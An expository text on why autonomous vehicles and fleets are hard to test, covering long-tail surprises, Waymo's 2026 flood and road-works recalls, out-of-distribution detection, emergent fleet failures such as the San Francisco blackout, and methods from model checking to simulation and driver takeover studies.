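When engineers encounter a surprise, they commonly fix the problem and keep driving. Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that this may barely reduce the total number of surprises if there are a huge number of kinds and each is very rare, a pattern engineers call a *long tail* or heavy tail. Fixing them helps more if there are only a few kinds and each happens fairly often.

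Suppose a fleet meets one dangerous surprise per million miles. That rate could come from 100 types of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, or from 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Now suppose the fleet drives 100 million miles, and the engineers permanently fix each type the first time it appears.

If there are 100 types of surprise, developers fix about 63 of them, and the rate of surprises falls by 63 per cent. If there are 100,000 types, they fix about 100, and the rate falls by 0.1 per cent. To reduce the rate by 63 per cent in that case, they would have to drive 100 billion miles, which would take Waymo more than five centuries at its 2026 pace.

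This calculation assumes that each fix removes exactly one type. That may well be true of rules written by hand, but a neural network that learns from pictures of one overturned lorry may also get better at recognising other obstacles, in which case a single fix removes many types. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and new types keep appearing, as electric scooters did. The argument therefore depends on how well fixes generalise, which engineers have to find out by experiment.

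A newspaper analysis of federal data, described in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. This is somewhat encouraging, but most crashes happen in fairly ordinary traffic, so the rate could fall for years while rare, unexpected situations still cause crashes.

### Estimating how many surprises will be new

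Engineers can use their own records to estimate how long the tail of rare situations is. The method comes from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a fleet of delivery robots has logged 10,000 surprises and sorted them into types. Some types, such as a bin across the pavement, appear hundreds of times, but 400 appear only once. Pick one of the 10,000 surprises at random, set it aside, and look for its type among the other 9,999. The type will be missing only if you picked one of the 400. So the chance that a randomly chosen surprise is unlike all the others is

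400/10,000 = 4%.

If the next surprise comes from the same conditions as those in the log, its chance of being new is about 4 per cent, according to the *Good–Turing estimate*. If 150 more types appear exactly twice in the log, the sampling error is about half a percentage point either way. Even at that rate, a fleet that logs 100 surprises a day would meet about four new types daily.

The estimate can also distinguish Koopman's two cases. Suppose the cars log surprises for 100 million miles before anyone fixes anything. They record about 100 surprises in either case. With 100 types, about 37 of the surprises are of types seen only once, so the estimate is about 37 per cent. With 100,000 types, nearly all the surprises are of types seen only once, so the estimate is close to 100 per cent. Once fixes begin, engineers have to keep logging each situation even if the car now handles it. Otherwise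 a type seen once and then fixed will still count as seen only once, however often it recurs, and the estimate will be too high.

A serious weakness of the method is that it assumes conditions stay the same. The log contains no data on the first winter, a new town or a changed route. Waymo's conditions rarely stay the same for long. It started freeway service in three areas in November 2025, opened in San Antonio in February 2026, added freeways in Miami in May, and in September launched in Denver and added freeways in Austin.

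The estimate also assumes that surprises are independent. If five cars drive into the same badly marked road works, the log records that type five times, although the fleet has met only one such site. Counting cars instead of sites would make the estimate too low. The estimate also depends on how types are defined. Filing every incident under "road works" leaves few types seen only once, which lowers the estimate, whereas recording the exact arrangement of cones makes nearly every incident new, which raises it. The estimate does not distinguish harmless surprises from fatal ones.

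### The flood recall

On 20 April 2026, 4.42 inches of rain fell at San Antonio's airport, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). An empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept driving. Waymo reported this to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the current swept the car into Salado Creek.

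That same day, Waymo used weather rules and changes to the cars' maps to restrict its cars at times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood. On 24 April its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. The cars did not have to go back to a workshop, because Waymo owns them all and had already applied the restrictions.

The restrictions kept cars away from likely floods but did not correct the decision to drive on. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and told Waymo to file a description of it.

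In this case the software detected the floodwater, a known hazard, but wrongly slowed the car instead of stopping it. The makers may have had a reason for choosing to slow, since a car that stops on a fast road risks being hit from behind, and most standing water is shallow. Tests that included flooded roads might still have missed the problem if the testers had tried only puddles or only slow streets.

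A month later, cars drove into floodwater in Atlanta despite the restrictions. Videos showed at least one stalled in water nearly up to its headlights. On 20 May, another car repeatedly drove a local journalist through flooded roads before leaving her stranded. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities.

On 18 November, downtown San Francisco received 2.31 inches of rain, nearly as much as it usually gets in all of November. Waymo had been monitoring the storm for hours and had reduced the number of its cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). It suspended service shortly after 11 a.m., but the mayor said at least five cars had become stuck in flooded streets.

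Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that one of the Waymo cars stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole, blocking one of the few lanes still open to drivers. This is nearly the opposite of the San Antonio error, because the car stayed out of the worst of the water but got in everyone else's way. The recall concerned faster roads, so these incidents on city streets do not prove that its restrictions failed, but they do show that "stop for floodwater" would be an incomplete requirement.

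When forecasters predicted more storms the following week, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service in advance, at 4 a.m. on 23 November. *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that responsible operation includes "knowing when to stay off the roads."

### The construction-zone recall

The second recall concerned closed freeway lanes. On 11 April 2026 one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned road works, and on 19 April five more did so. The cars did not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them.

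On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane and into active road works. Waymo found two causes, which could occur together. Some software failed to recognise the construction zone, and some gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day. Its Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles.

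This time Waymo had a software remedy, which it describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down if it might already be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began installing the update on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

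Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents. The company narrowed the cars' freeway operations so that they would encounter fewer closures. Then, on 9 November, three cars drove into a coned-off section, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the eleven incidents.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November. Its spokesperson told KQED that the entries were "recurring incursions" that came after earlier restrictions and corrective action (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide, which it had allowed in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November it filed another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. The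 next day it said it was still working on the remedy (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

There were thirteen entries into closed lanes before the June update and eleven incidents in the autumn. Without the freeway mileage for each period, we can't tell whether the rate went up or down. But the autumn incidents show that a fix for thirteen known entries did not cover every way into a closed lane, as Koopman would have expected. NHTSA is similarly investigating whether an earlier update stopped the cars from passing school buses.

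The two recalls involved floods and road works, which any tester would think to list. The cars failed on particular versions of them, so in these two cases the difficulty came more from variety within familiar categories than from exotic events.

### Narrowing the domain

Waymo first responded to both problems by narrowing the domain. This is quick, and it protects immediately if the car or its operator can reliably tell where the boundary is. Keeping cars off freeways is easy because freeways are on the map. Closed lanes are harder to exclude because a lane may have been open an hour earlier, and the car has to learn of the closure from a notice or recognise the cones. If it could always do that, there would be little need to exclude closed lanes.

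A company can cancel service when forecasters expect a storm, but it can't predict which junction will flood. To be safe, it has to suspend service in far more places than the dangerous ones, so passengers lose a service that would mostly have worked.

Cars already on the road also need to leave it safely when conditions move outside the domain. Makers have to test this, including when many cars need to leave at once, as during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

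Military users have less freedom to limit the conditions in which a system operates. A taxi company can wait for better weather, but opponents may create the conditions in which a drone works badly.

### Scenario databases

Makers and researchers also collect scenarios in databases, so that every team can test situations that surprised one of them. In 2018 Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer proposed describing each scenario at three levels of detail. A *functional* scenario is a sentence, such as "cones close the lane ahead". A *logical* scenario adds ranges, such as 3 to 15 metres between cones and speeds of 80 to 110 km/h. A *concrete* scenario fixes every value, such as 12 metres and 100 km/h, so a simulator can run it. A program can generate thousands of concrete scenarios from one logical scenario.

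This suits the kind of variety that caused the recalls. Engineers could vary the cone spacing, add a braking lorry that might make the car swerve through a gap, and repeat the whole set of tests before every release.

Judging when a database is complete is much harder. In 2007 Najm and colleagues, working for NHTSA, sorted American crashes into 37 scenarios that covered about 99 per cent of crashes involving light vehicles. The list is short because its categories are broad, and it describes crashes by human drivers. An autonomous car that avoids all the usual human errors may still drive between two cones that almost any person would recognise as a barrier. Makers also have an incentive to tune their software to a published list, so evaluators need to keep some scenarios secret.

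### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If testers can't list every situation, the machine might be able to detect when it is in an unfamiliar one. Researchers call this *out-of-distribution detection*. The simplest method uses the network's confidence. A classifier divides 100 per cent among its labels, and the detector raises an alarm if no label gets a large share. But networks are often confident about pictures unlike anything in their training data. Other methods examine the network's internal activity, or train it on street scenes with unrelated objects pasted in.

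Detectors have improved a lot on some tests. *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan and colleagues' 2021 test, includes street pictures with unexpected objects, such as animals on the road. Detectors have to mark the pixels that belong to those objects. When set to catch 95 per cent of those pixels, the simple confidence method also wrongly marked about 72 per cent of the ordinary ones. In 2024 Delić and colleagues reduced that figure to about 2 per cent. However, the test has only 100 pictures, and most of the unusual objects in them are easy for a person to spot.

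Subtler differences are harder to detect. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues compared detectors on general photographs in a benchmark called OpenOOD v1.5. They gave each detector many pairs of pictures, one familiar and one not, and measured how often it gave the unfamiliar picture the higher score. One of the stronger methods succeeded about 96 per cent of the time when the unfamiliar pictures were very different from the training data, but only about 78 per cent of the time when they were similar, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Scores fell sharply when the researchers added familiar objects in unfamiliar styles or conditions, because the detectors tended to flag those too. On a road, such a detector could flag pedestrians just because there is fog.

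Even a good detector can produce too many false alarms because unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of familiar ones. The car checks one scene per second, and one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In ten hours it checks 36,000 scenes, catches three or four unfamiliar ones and raises about 720 false alarms, or one every 50 seconds. A car that stopped each time would be useless and probably dangerous. Raising the threshold for flagging a scene reduces the false alarms, but the detector then misses more unfamiliar scenes.

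Combining evidence over several seconds would help filter out false alarms, many of which vanish while a real obstacle stays in view. It wouldn't help with a scene in which every object is familiar but the combination is strange. A lorry carrying traffic lights is a well-known example, because a car may recognise the lights and treat them as signals. In 2023 Elhafsi and colleagues gave a language model a list of the objects in such scenes and prompted it to reason about whether any of them could mislead a driving system, and it could often identify the problem. But a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second it waits for an answer, so a slow model can help plan what to do next but can't be relied on in an emergency.

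## Why do parts that pass their tests misbehave together?

Machines that work well on their own can cause trouble in combination. In the summer of 2024, Waymo's cars kept people in San Francisco awake by honking at each other in a car park at night. The company had recently made its cars honk when another vehicle reversed towards them, which is a sensible way to avoid low-speed collisions. But dozens of these cars were manoeuvring in one small space, so they kept setting off each other's horns.

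The 2015 report's term for this is emergent behaviour, which covers three different problems. Features inside one machine can interfere with each other. Separate machines can react to one another. Many copies of one program can also respond to the same event in the same way, even if the machines running them never interact.

### Features inside one machine

NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent in December 1999. A review board concluded that the most probable cause was an interaction between its legs and its landing software. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the ground, and the jolt could briefly trigger the sensors meant to detect touchdown. The software stored the signal. At 40 metres it began checking whether the craft had landed, found the stored signal and shut down the engines.

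The legs, sensors and engines all worked as designed. Engineers had tested unfolding the legs on the complete lander, but a wiring mistake kept the sensors from working properly. They corrected the wiring but never repeated the test.

Telephone engineers have studied this problem since the 1980s under the name *feature interaction*. Suppose a parent blocks calls from the home phone to a certain number. A child then calls a friend, whose phone forwards calls to the blocked number. The phone system can't both block the call and forward it, and the requirements for each feature don't determine which it should do. A machine with 30 features has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three that could conflict like this.

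### Machines that react to each other

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen distance from the one ahead. In 2019, Gunter and colleagues examined seven car models with this feature, using data from more than 1,200 miles of driving behind another car. They concluded that all seven amplify disturbances, which means that if the car ahead slows down a little, the follower slows down a little more.

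One such car does no harm by itself. But when the researchers drove a line of identical cars, a 6 mph slowdown at the front grew to 25 mph further back, at which point the last car's cruise control disengaged. Such growth is exponential. If each car slows by 20 per cent more than the one ahead, the eighth follower slows by 6 × 1.2⁸, or about 26 mph.

Machines can also cause each other to stop. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) includes a video of three Waymo cars blocking a residential street. Two appear to have collided, and the third seems to have stopped when it detected them.

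The best-known military case happened in July 2025, when the US Navy tested drone boats from rival makers off California. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. From videos obtained by Reuters, The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stalled boat as a Corsair, built by Saronic, and the other as a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), built by BlackSea Technologies.

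A few weeks earlier, on 23 June, an unmanned boat had suddenly accelerated past the support boat towing it and capsized the support boat. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain from the water.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. That would fit the pattern, since different companies supplied the boats and some of the software that controlled them.

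However, this explanation rests on one anonymous source, although Reuters confirmed the videos with two sources and checked the boat's markings and the coastline. That source described both accidents in a single statement, so we can't tell which failures belong to which accident. The Navy and both makers declined to comment. Reuters also reported, citing two people, that the Pentagon had paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the collision was the reason.

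The Navy said the unmanned vessel in the June accident received an "inadvertent command" to start its engine, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Navy would not say whether a person or a malfunction had sent the command. The Maritime Executive blames a person, which goes further than the Navy's statement.

A GARC can run autonomously or by remote control, and the published accounts of the July collision don't establish which mode the moving boat was in. If somebody was steering it remotely, the collision is weak evidence about autonomy.

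The Navy still uses this type of boat. Jeans (2026), in *US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran*, reports that GARCs had spent more than 450 hours on patrol by late March 2026. By the 3/λ rule, even 450 hours without a failure would support only a claim of fewer than one failure per 150 hours. One source told Jeans that another GARC had recently become inoperable during a failed test in the Middle East.

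### The San Francisco blackout

Suppose each of 1,000 driverless cars has a one in 1,000 chance of being stuck at any given moment. If they get stuck independently, one will be stuck on average, and the chance that 100 are stuck at once is less than one in 10¹⁵⁰. But cars in a fleet run the same software and depend on the same support staff, so one event can affect them all.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote employee before proceeding, and waits for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so they could clearly handle one. Trouble arose because too many cars requested confirmation at about the same time.

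According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and replies began to take longer, so cars stood waiting for them at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals in its summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure must refer to stops, since there were only 829 cars.

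Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. Even if every one had happened at a dark signal, cars would have made more than three quarters of the 7,000 crossings without a long stop. A tester who watched one car at one dark signal would probably have passed the car.

The consequences were still serious. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A public transport vehicle lost 41 minutes. The agency warns that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded.

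The overload also affected the Waymo hotline that the city used to get cars moved. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes of calls on hold. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. At the hearing, Waymo said that the surge in requests from cars had delayed answers on the hotline. The mayor ended up texting the company's co-chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

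Suspending the service did not end the problem quickly. Most of the city's reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., probably in part because empty cars still had to cross dark intersections to return to a depot.

### The arithmetic of waiting for a reply

A system that works well all year can fail within an hour, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. The number of busy agents equals the number of requests per hour multiplied by the number of hours each reply takes.

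Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and each reply takes an average of 30 seconds. That makes 100 requests and 50 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy about one agent. The company would want two, because if requests arrive independently and reply times vary randomly, the average car would wait two and a half minutes with one agent but about six seconds with two.

Now a blackout makes every car ask once every ten minutes. There are 6,000 requests an hour, and answering them takes 50 agents.

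A cautious company might have 25 agents on duty, far more than it normally needs. They can answer 50 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer once every 20 minutes. If each car drives for ten minutes between a reply and its next request, it spends the other ten stopped, so about 500 cars are blocking the road at any moment.

This calculation does not depend on how well an individual car drives. That is a good reason to make operators meet additional permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size, as Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, propose in a Cyprus Mail article.

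William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had not needed confirmation. Removing that step would have prevented the queue, but it exists for cases in which the car might be wrong. Without it, the cars could make the same misjudgement at every dark signal in the city.

Waymo has since moved closer to his position. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. A sudden rise in requests also triggers an internal alert. At the hearing, the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation with real figures.

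The remedy also addresses only one shared weakness. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

A fallback that is reasonable for one car can be harmful for a fleet. Gioino (2026) reports that over a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze at the same time in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, some on overpasses and elevated roads. Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours.

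Police attributed the Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan to a "system failure" while the investigation was still under way, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. According to a later commentary, iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum risk" response, and they stopped where they were. Several other vehicles then hit them from behind.

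Stopping may well be the safest thing for a single car to do when it loses its connection, but if a hundred cars lose theirs together and stop, they block the main roads. iFeng also reports that a draft Chinese national standard would require a car with an unstable connection or no remote help to handle the situation itself.

### Does "emergent" just mean "unspecified"?

One objection is that calling the behaviour in these cases emergent makes it sound mysterious, when somebody just forgot to write a requirement. The queue calculation needs only multiplication, and anyone at Waymo could have done it before the blackout. An engineer who had asked what happens when two of the cars reverse towards each other would not have been surprised by the honking.

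The Department of Defense's list of gaps partly supports this view. The requirements the department found missing in 2015 included measures of how well machines work together in groups of ten or more. Its description of emergent behaviour also refers to "unintended consequences", and whether a consequence is unintended depends on what the designers had in mind.

The objection matters in practice because engineers can search for missing requirements systematically. In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, a method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, analysts list every command or piece of feedback that passes between parts of a system, including its human staff. For each command, they ask what happens if it never comes, comes when it shouldn't, comes too early or too late, or lasts for the wrong length of time. Asking what happens if the confirmation of a dark signal comes too late would lead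 them to ask how many cars could be waiting at once.

But some behaviour is hard to find with this kind of search. In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau proposed calling a pattern *weakly emergent* if the only way to derive it from the parts and their rules is to simulate them step by step. Traffic in a whole city may be an example. An analyst can know each driver's rule exactly and still need a simulation to learn where jams will form.

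The accidents and stoppages described here mostly look like missing requirements, so the objection seems largely right about the failures seen so far. It is less convincing as a reason to drop the category, because engineers can't write a requirement for each of thousands of possible interactions and need methods that reveal which ones matter.

### What designed experiments leave out

The Department of Defense has doubts about using design of experiments to test autonomous machines. One reason to share them is that the method saves test runs by trying only a few combinations of factors.

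Suppose testers want to know what delays a delivery robot. They consider three factors with two levels each, which gives eight combinations, and run only four of them:

| Run | Robots on the street | Radio link | Weather | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few | Fast | Rain | 0 seconds |
| 2 | Many | Fast | Dry | 0 seconds |
| 3 | Few | Slow | Dry | 0 seconds |
| 4 | Many | Slow | Rain | 40 seconds |

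The design is balanced, since each level appears twice and each pair of levels from two different factors appears once. Rain actually has no effect, and the delay occurs only when many robots share a slow link. But the average delay in the tests is 20 seconds in rain and zero in dry weather, so rain appears to matter as much as the other two factors. If the testers add up the three apparent effects, they will predict a delay of 20 seconds for many robots with a slow link on a dry street, where the real delay is 40 seconds.

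Larger designs can separate the effects of single factors from those of pairs. Ten two-level factors have 1,024 combinations, but a standard design with 128 runs can estimate the effect of each factor and each pair if interactions among three or more factors are negligible. Those interactions are negligible in much of engineering, which is why the method works so well.

The backlog during the blackout came from an interaction of at least three factors: many cars, many dark signals, and a rule that made cars wait for a limited number of people. Removing any one of them would have prevented it. Testers who use a design that treats three-way interactions as negligible could miss such an effect or attribute it to something else.

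Tests can also miss thresholds. With 25 agents and 1,000 cars, practically nobody waits when each car makes a request once every ten hours, or even once an hour. The queue begins to grow when the interval falls to about 20 minutes. Testers who extrapolate in a straight line from the first two rates will wrongly predict no waiting at ten-minute intervals. Learning complicates testing further, because a machine that learns may behave differently in the fourth run than it did in the first.

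Covering arrays don't assume that interactions are negligible and would include every three-way combination, but they help only if the testers have listed the right factors. In a test of a single car, testers wouldn't normally list the number of other cars waiting for the same employee.

### Failures that no oracle recognises

Even if a test produces the bad behaviour, someone has to notice it. At a dark traffic signal, a Waymo car stopped, requested confirmation, waited and drove on. A test oracle that checks each of these steps against the car's requirements would pass every car, even though the cars had formed a queue.

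A fleet therefore needs oracles of its own, and California already had something close to one. Its regulators define a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside assistance. That rule produced the count of 1,593. But Waymo objected that without an expert's review of each stop, nobody can be certain that every car needed assistance. The count may include cars that were just waiting in traffic. Regulators can use it to detect that something unusual happened, but not to separate harmful stops from ordinary ones.

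Elaine Weyuker discussed programs of this kind in 1982, calling them "non-testable" because nobody can say in practice what the correct output is. *Metamorphic testing*, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, checks whether two outputs are related as they should be, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. For a fleet of delivery robots, adding staff should not make the average wait longer, and closing one street should not stop robots on the other side of town. If a simulation breaks such a rule, something is wrong.

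Zhou and Sun used the same idea on Baidu's open-source driving software in 2019. They added random points to lidar data outside the area the car was supposed to examine. This should never make an obstacle inside the area disappear, but sometimes it did.

These rules can catch failures that nobody specifically imagined, but each covers only the relation it describes. A broader approach is to monitor many fleet statistics and call a person when one looks abnormal. Waymo's new alert for sudden rises in requests works this way. This approach depends on somebody recognising the problem in time, and in the blackout less than an hour passed between the surge and the suspension of service.

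### Checking every behaviour of a small group

Model checking can find interactions that testers would not think to try. Suppose delivery robots meet at a crossroads with four arms, at most one robot on each arm, and each robot gives way to any robot on its right. All 14 possible arrangements of one, two or three robots pass testing, because at least one robot has nobody on its right. With four robots, each waits for the one on its right and none of them ever moves.

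A model checker examines all 16 arrangements, including the empty crossroads, and reports the one that gets stuck, so nobody has to think of testing four cars beforehand.

Swarms quickly become too big for a model checker to examine every combination of robot states. If each of 100 robots can be in any of five states, such as searching, carrying and resting, the swarm has 5¹⁰⁰ (about 8 × 10⁶⁹) possible combinations. If the robots are identical, the checker can record only how many are in each state. That leaves 4,598,126 possibilities, which a computer can handle. Konur, Dixon and Fisher used such counts in 2012 to analyse a swarm of robots foraging for food with probabilistic model checking.

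The counts leave out the robots' positions, so they can show how many robots are likely to be searching after an hour but not whether four of them will meet at a crossroads. Dixon and colleagues kept the positions when they checked a rule meant to hold a swarm together, so they could check only very small swarms on small grids.

### Proofs for any number of machines

Engineers would like a proof that still holds as a fleet grows. Sometimes they can get one from a property of neighbouring machines. If no car ever slows down by more than the car ahead of it, then by induction no car in the line slows by more than the first, however long the line is. Testers can check that condition with two cars. All seven models in the cruise-control study failed it, so testers could have predicted trouble in a long line from a two-car test.

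Other properties have a *cutoff*, a group size beyond which larger groups show no new kinds of behaviour. Suppose the robots at the crossroads share a single permission to go, which passes from one arm to the next in a ring. Emerson and Namjoshi proved in 1995 that, for rings of this kind, checking those with two to five members is enough to settle several types of property for every size.

However, cutoffs depend on the rule. Under the give-way rule, a roundabout with ten entrances gets stuck only when all ten are occupied, so tests with nine robots always pass. Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that no program can correctly decide, for every such system, whether a property holds at all sizes.

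For restricted classes of swarm, a program can determine whether the swarm has a given emergent property. In 2015 Kouvaros and Lomuscio published a procedure that does this for identical agents with simple local rules, and demonstrated it on a rule for keeping robots together. The procedure uses a finite check to cover the infinite number of possible swarm sizes.

Proofs of this type often assume that every member works. A single stalled robot that holds the permission to go would stop all the others, even if the proof is correct for working robots. In 2018 Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano addressed this with a method for calculating the largest proportion of faulty agents a swarm can contain before a property fails. The assumption that the agents are identical is harder to maintain in service. During an update, half a fleet may run the old software and half the new, and a naval exercise may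 mix boats from several makers. Assume-guarantee proofs suit such mixtures better, if the makers agree on the guarantees.

### Simulating the whole city

Simulation needs fewer simplifications than proof. In 2015 the Department of Defense noted that industry was increasingly using simulation to check groups of machines, but that military programmes had yet to replace many physical tests with it.

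In 2019, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues studied what would happen if hackers stopped many connected cars at once. They simulated traffic on multi-lane roads, then combined the results with a map of Manhattan to calculate when blocked streets would split the city into disconnected areas. Stopping 20 per cent of cars at random during rush hour stopped all traffic. Stopping 10 per cent left some routes open, but emergency vehicles could no longer get through quickly.

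The simulation applies to stalled cars whatever stopped them, but its percentages shouldn't be read as safe limits. The 829 Waymo cars were surely far less than 10 per cent of San Francisco's traffic, yet they delayed an ambulance and a fire crew. One likely reason is that the simulation stopped cars at random places, whereas the blackout stopped many at intersections, where one car can block two streets.

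A simulator can also help engineers design the rules. In 2018 Vásárhelyi and colleagues wanted a flock of drones to fly in a confined area without hitting each other or the boundary. They scored each simulated flight on measures such as collisions, speed and how well the flock stayed together, which gave them an oracle for the whole group. An evolutionary program then adjusted the flying rules to improve the score. The team simulated flocks of up to 1,000 drones with delayed messages and imprecise positions, and confirmed the results outdoors with 30 real drones.

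## What must be tested when people and machines share the work?

Simulations of flocks and cities seldom include the people who supervise the machines, yet approvals of unmanned vehicles have long depended on those people. In 2015 the Department of Defense observed that certification often assumes a human operator will make up for brittle software by monitoring the machine, shutting it down or helping it recover. If the delivery robot freezes in front of a fallen branch, its makers can write that a supervisor will guide it around and treat the problem as solved.

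The department expected operator intervention to become a weaker remedy for two reasons. An operator can step in sensibly only if she understands what the machine is doing, which gets harder as its behaviour becomes less predictable. Military operators whose radio links are jammed will also have only intermittent contact with the machine, so they will often have to decide without knowing what led to the problem.

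The department also quotes a 2014 report on civil aviation by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, which made a related argument. In the twentieth century, nearly all the intelligence in an aircraft came from its crew. Regulators could approve the aircraft against one set of standards and the pilots against another, because the two sets hardly affected each other. Once software makes some of the decisions, regulators can no longer assess the two separately. A pilot may be good at everything except noticing when a particular autopilot has misread its sensors, and neither her licence exam nor the aircraft's certification tests that. The council concluded that even a useful method for checking the software would not assess the combination of crew and machine.

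### Trust, modes and awareness

A person has *calibrated trust* when she relies on a machine as much as its reliability in that situation warrants. Suppose the delivery robot judges crossings well when they are dry but badly when they are wet. A supervisor who leaves it alone in dry weather and checks it in the rain has calibrated trust. A supervisor who thinks it is 95 per cent reliable everywhere may be right on average, but she trusts it too much in the rain and wastes time checking it in dry weather.

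*Mode confusion* means believing a machine is in a different operating mode from the one it is in. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. French investigators thought the crew might have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that read the same two digits as 3,300 feet per minute, a descent several times faster. Testing the autopilot and the pilots separately could miss this kind of confusion.

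The psychologist Mica Endsley defines *situation awareness* as noticing what is around you, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. People lose it when they stop following events. A supervisor who switches to a robot's camera may see a van at once, but she won't know it has been reversing if she missed the last ten seconds.

Automation tends to cause this loss. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator the parts they couldn't automate. The operator then gets less practice, has less to do most of the time, and faces harder problems when needed.

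### How fast drivers take back control

Cars that drive themselves for only part of a journey let researchers measure a handover directly. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulator and reads or plays a game while the car drives. When something blocks the lane ahead, an alarm sounds, and the researchers time how long the volunteer takes to steer or brake.

In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies that reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions. The mean of those averages was 2.7 seconds, but they ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers reacted faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already done one takeover in the experiment. They were slower when they were holding a phone or looking at another task. Conditions with longer averages had more variation between drivers.

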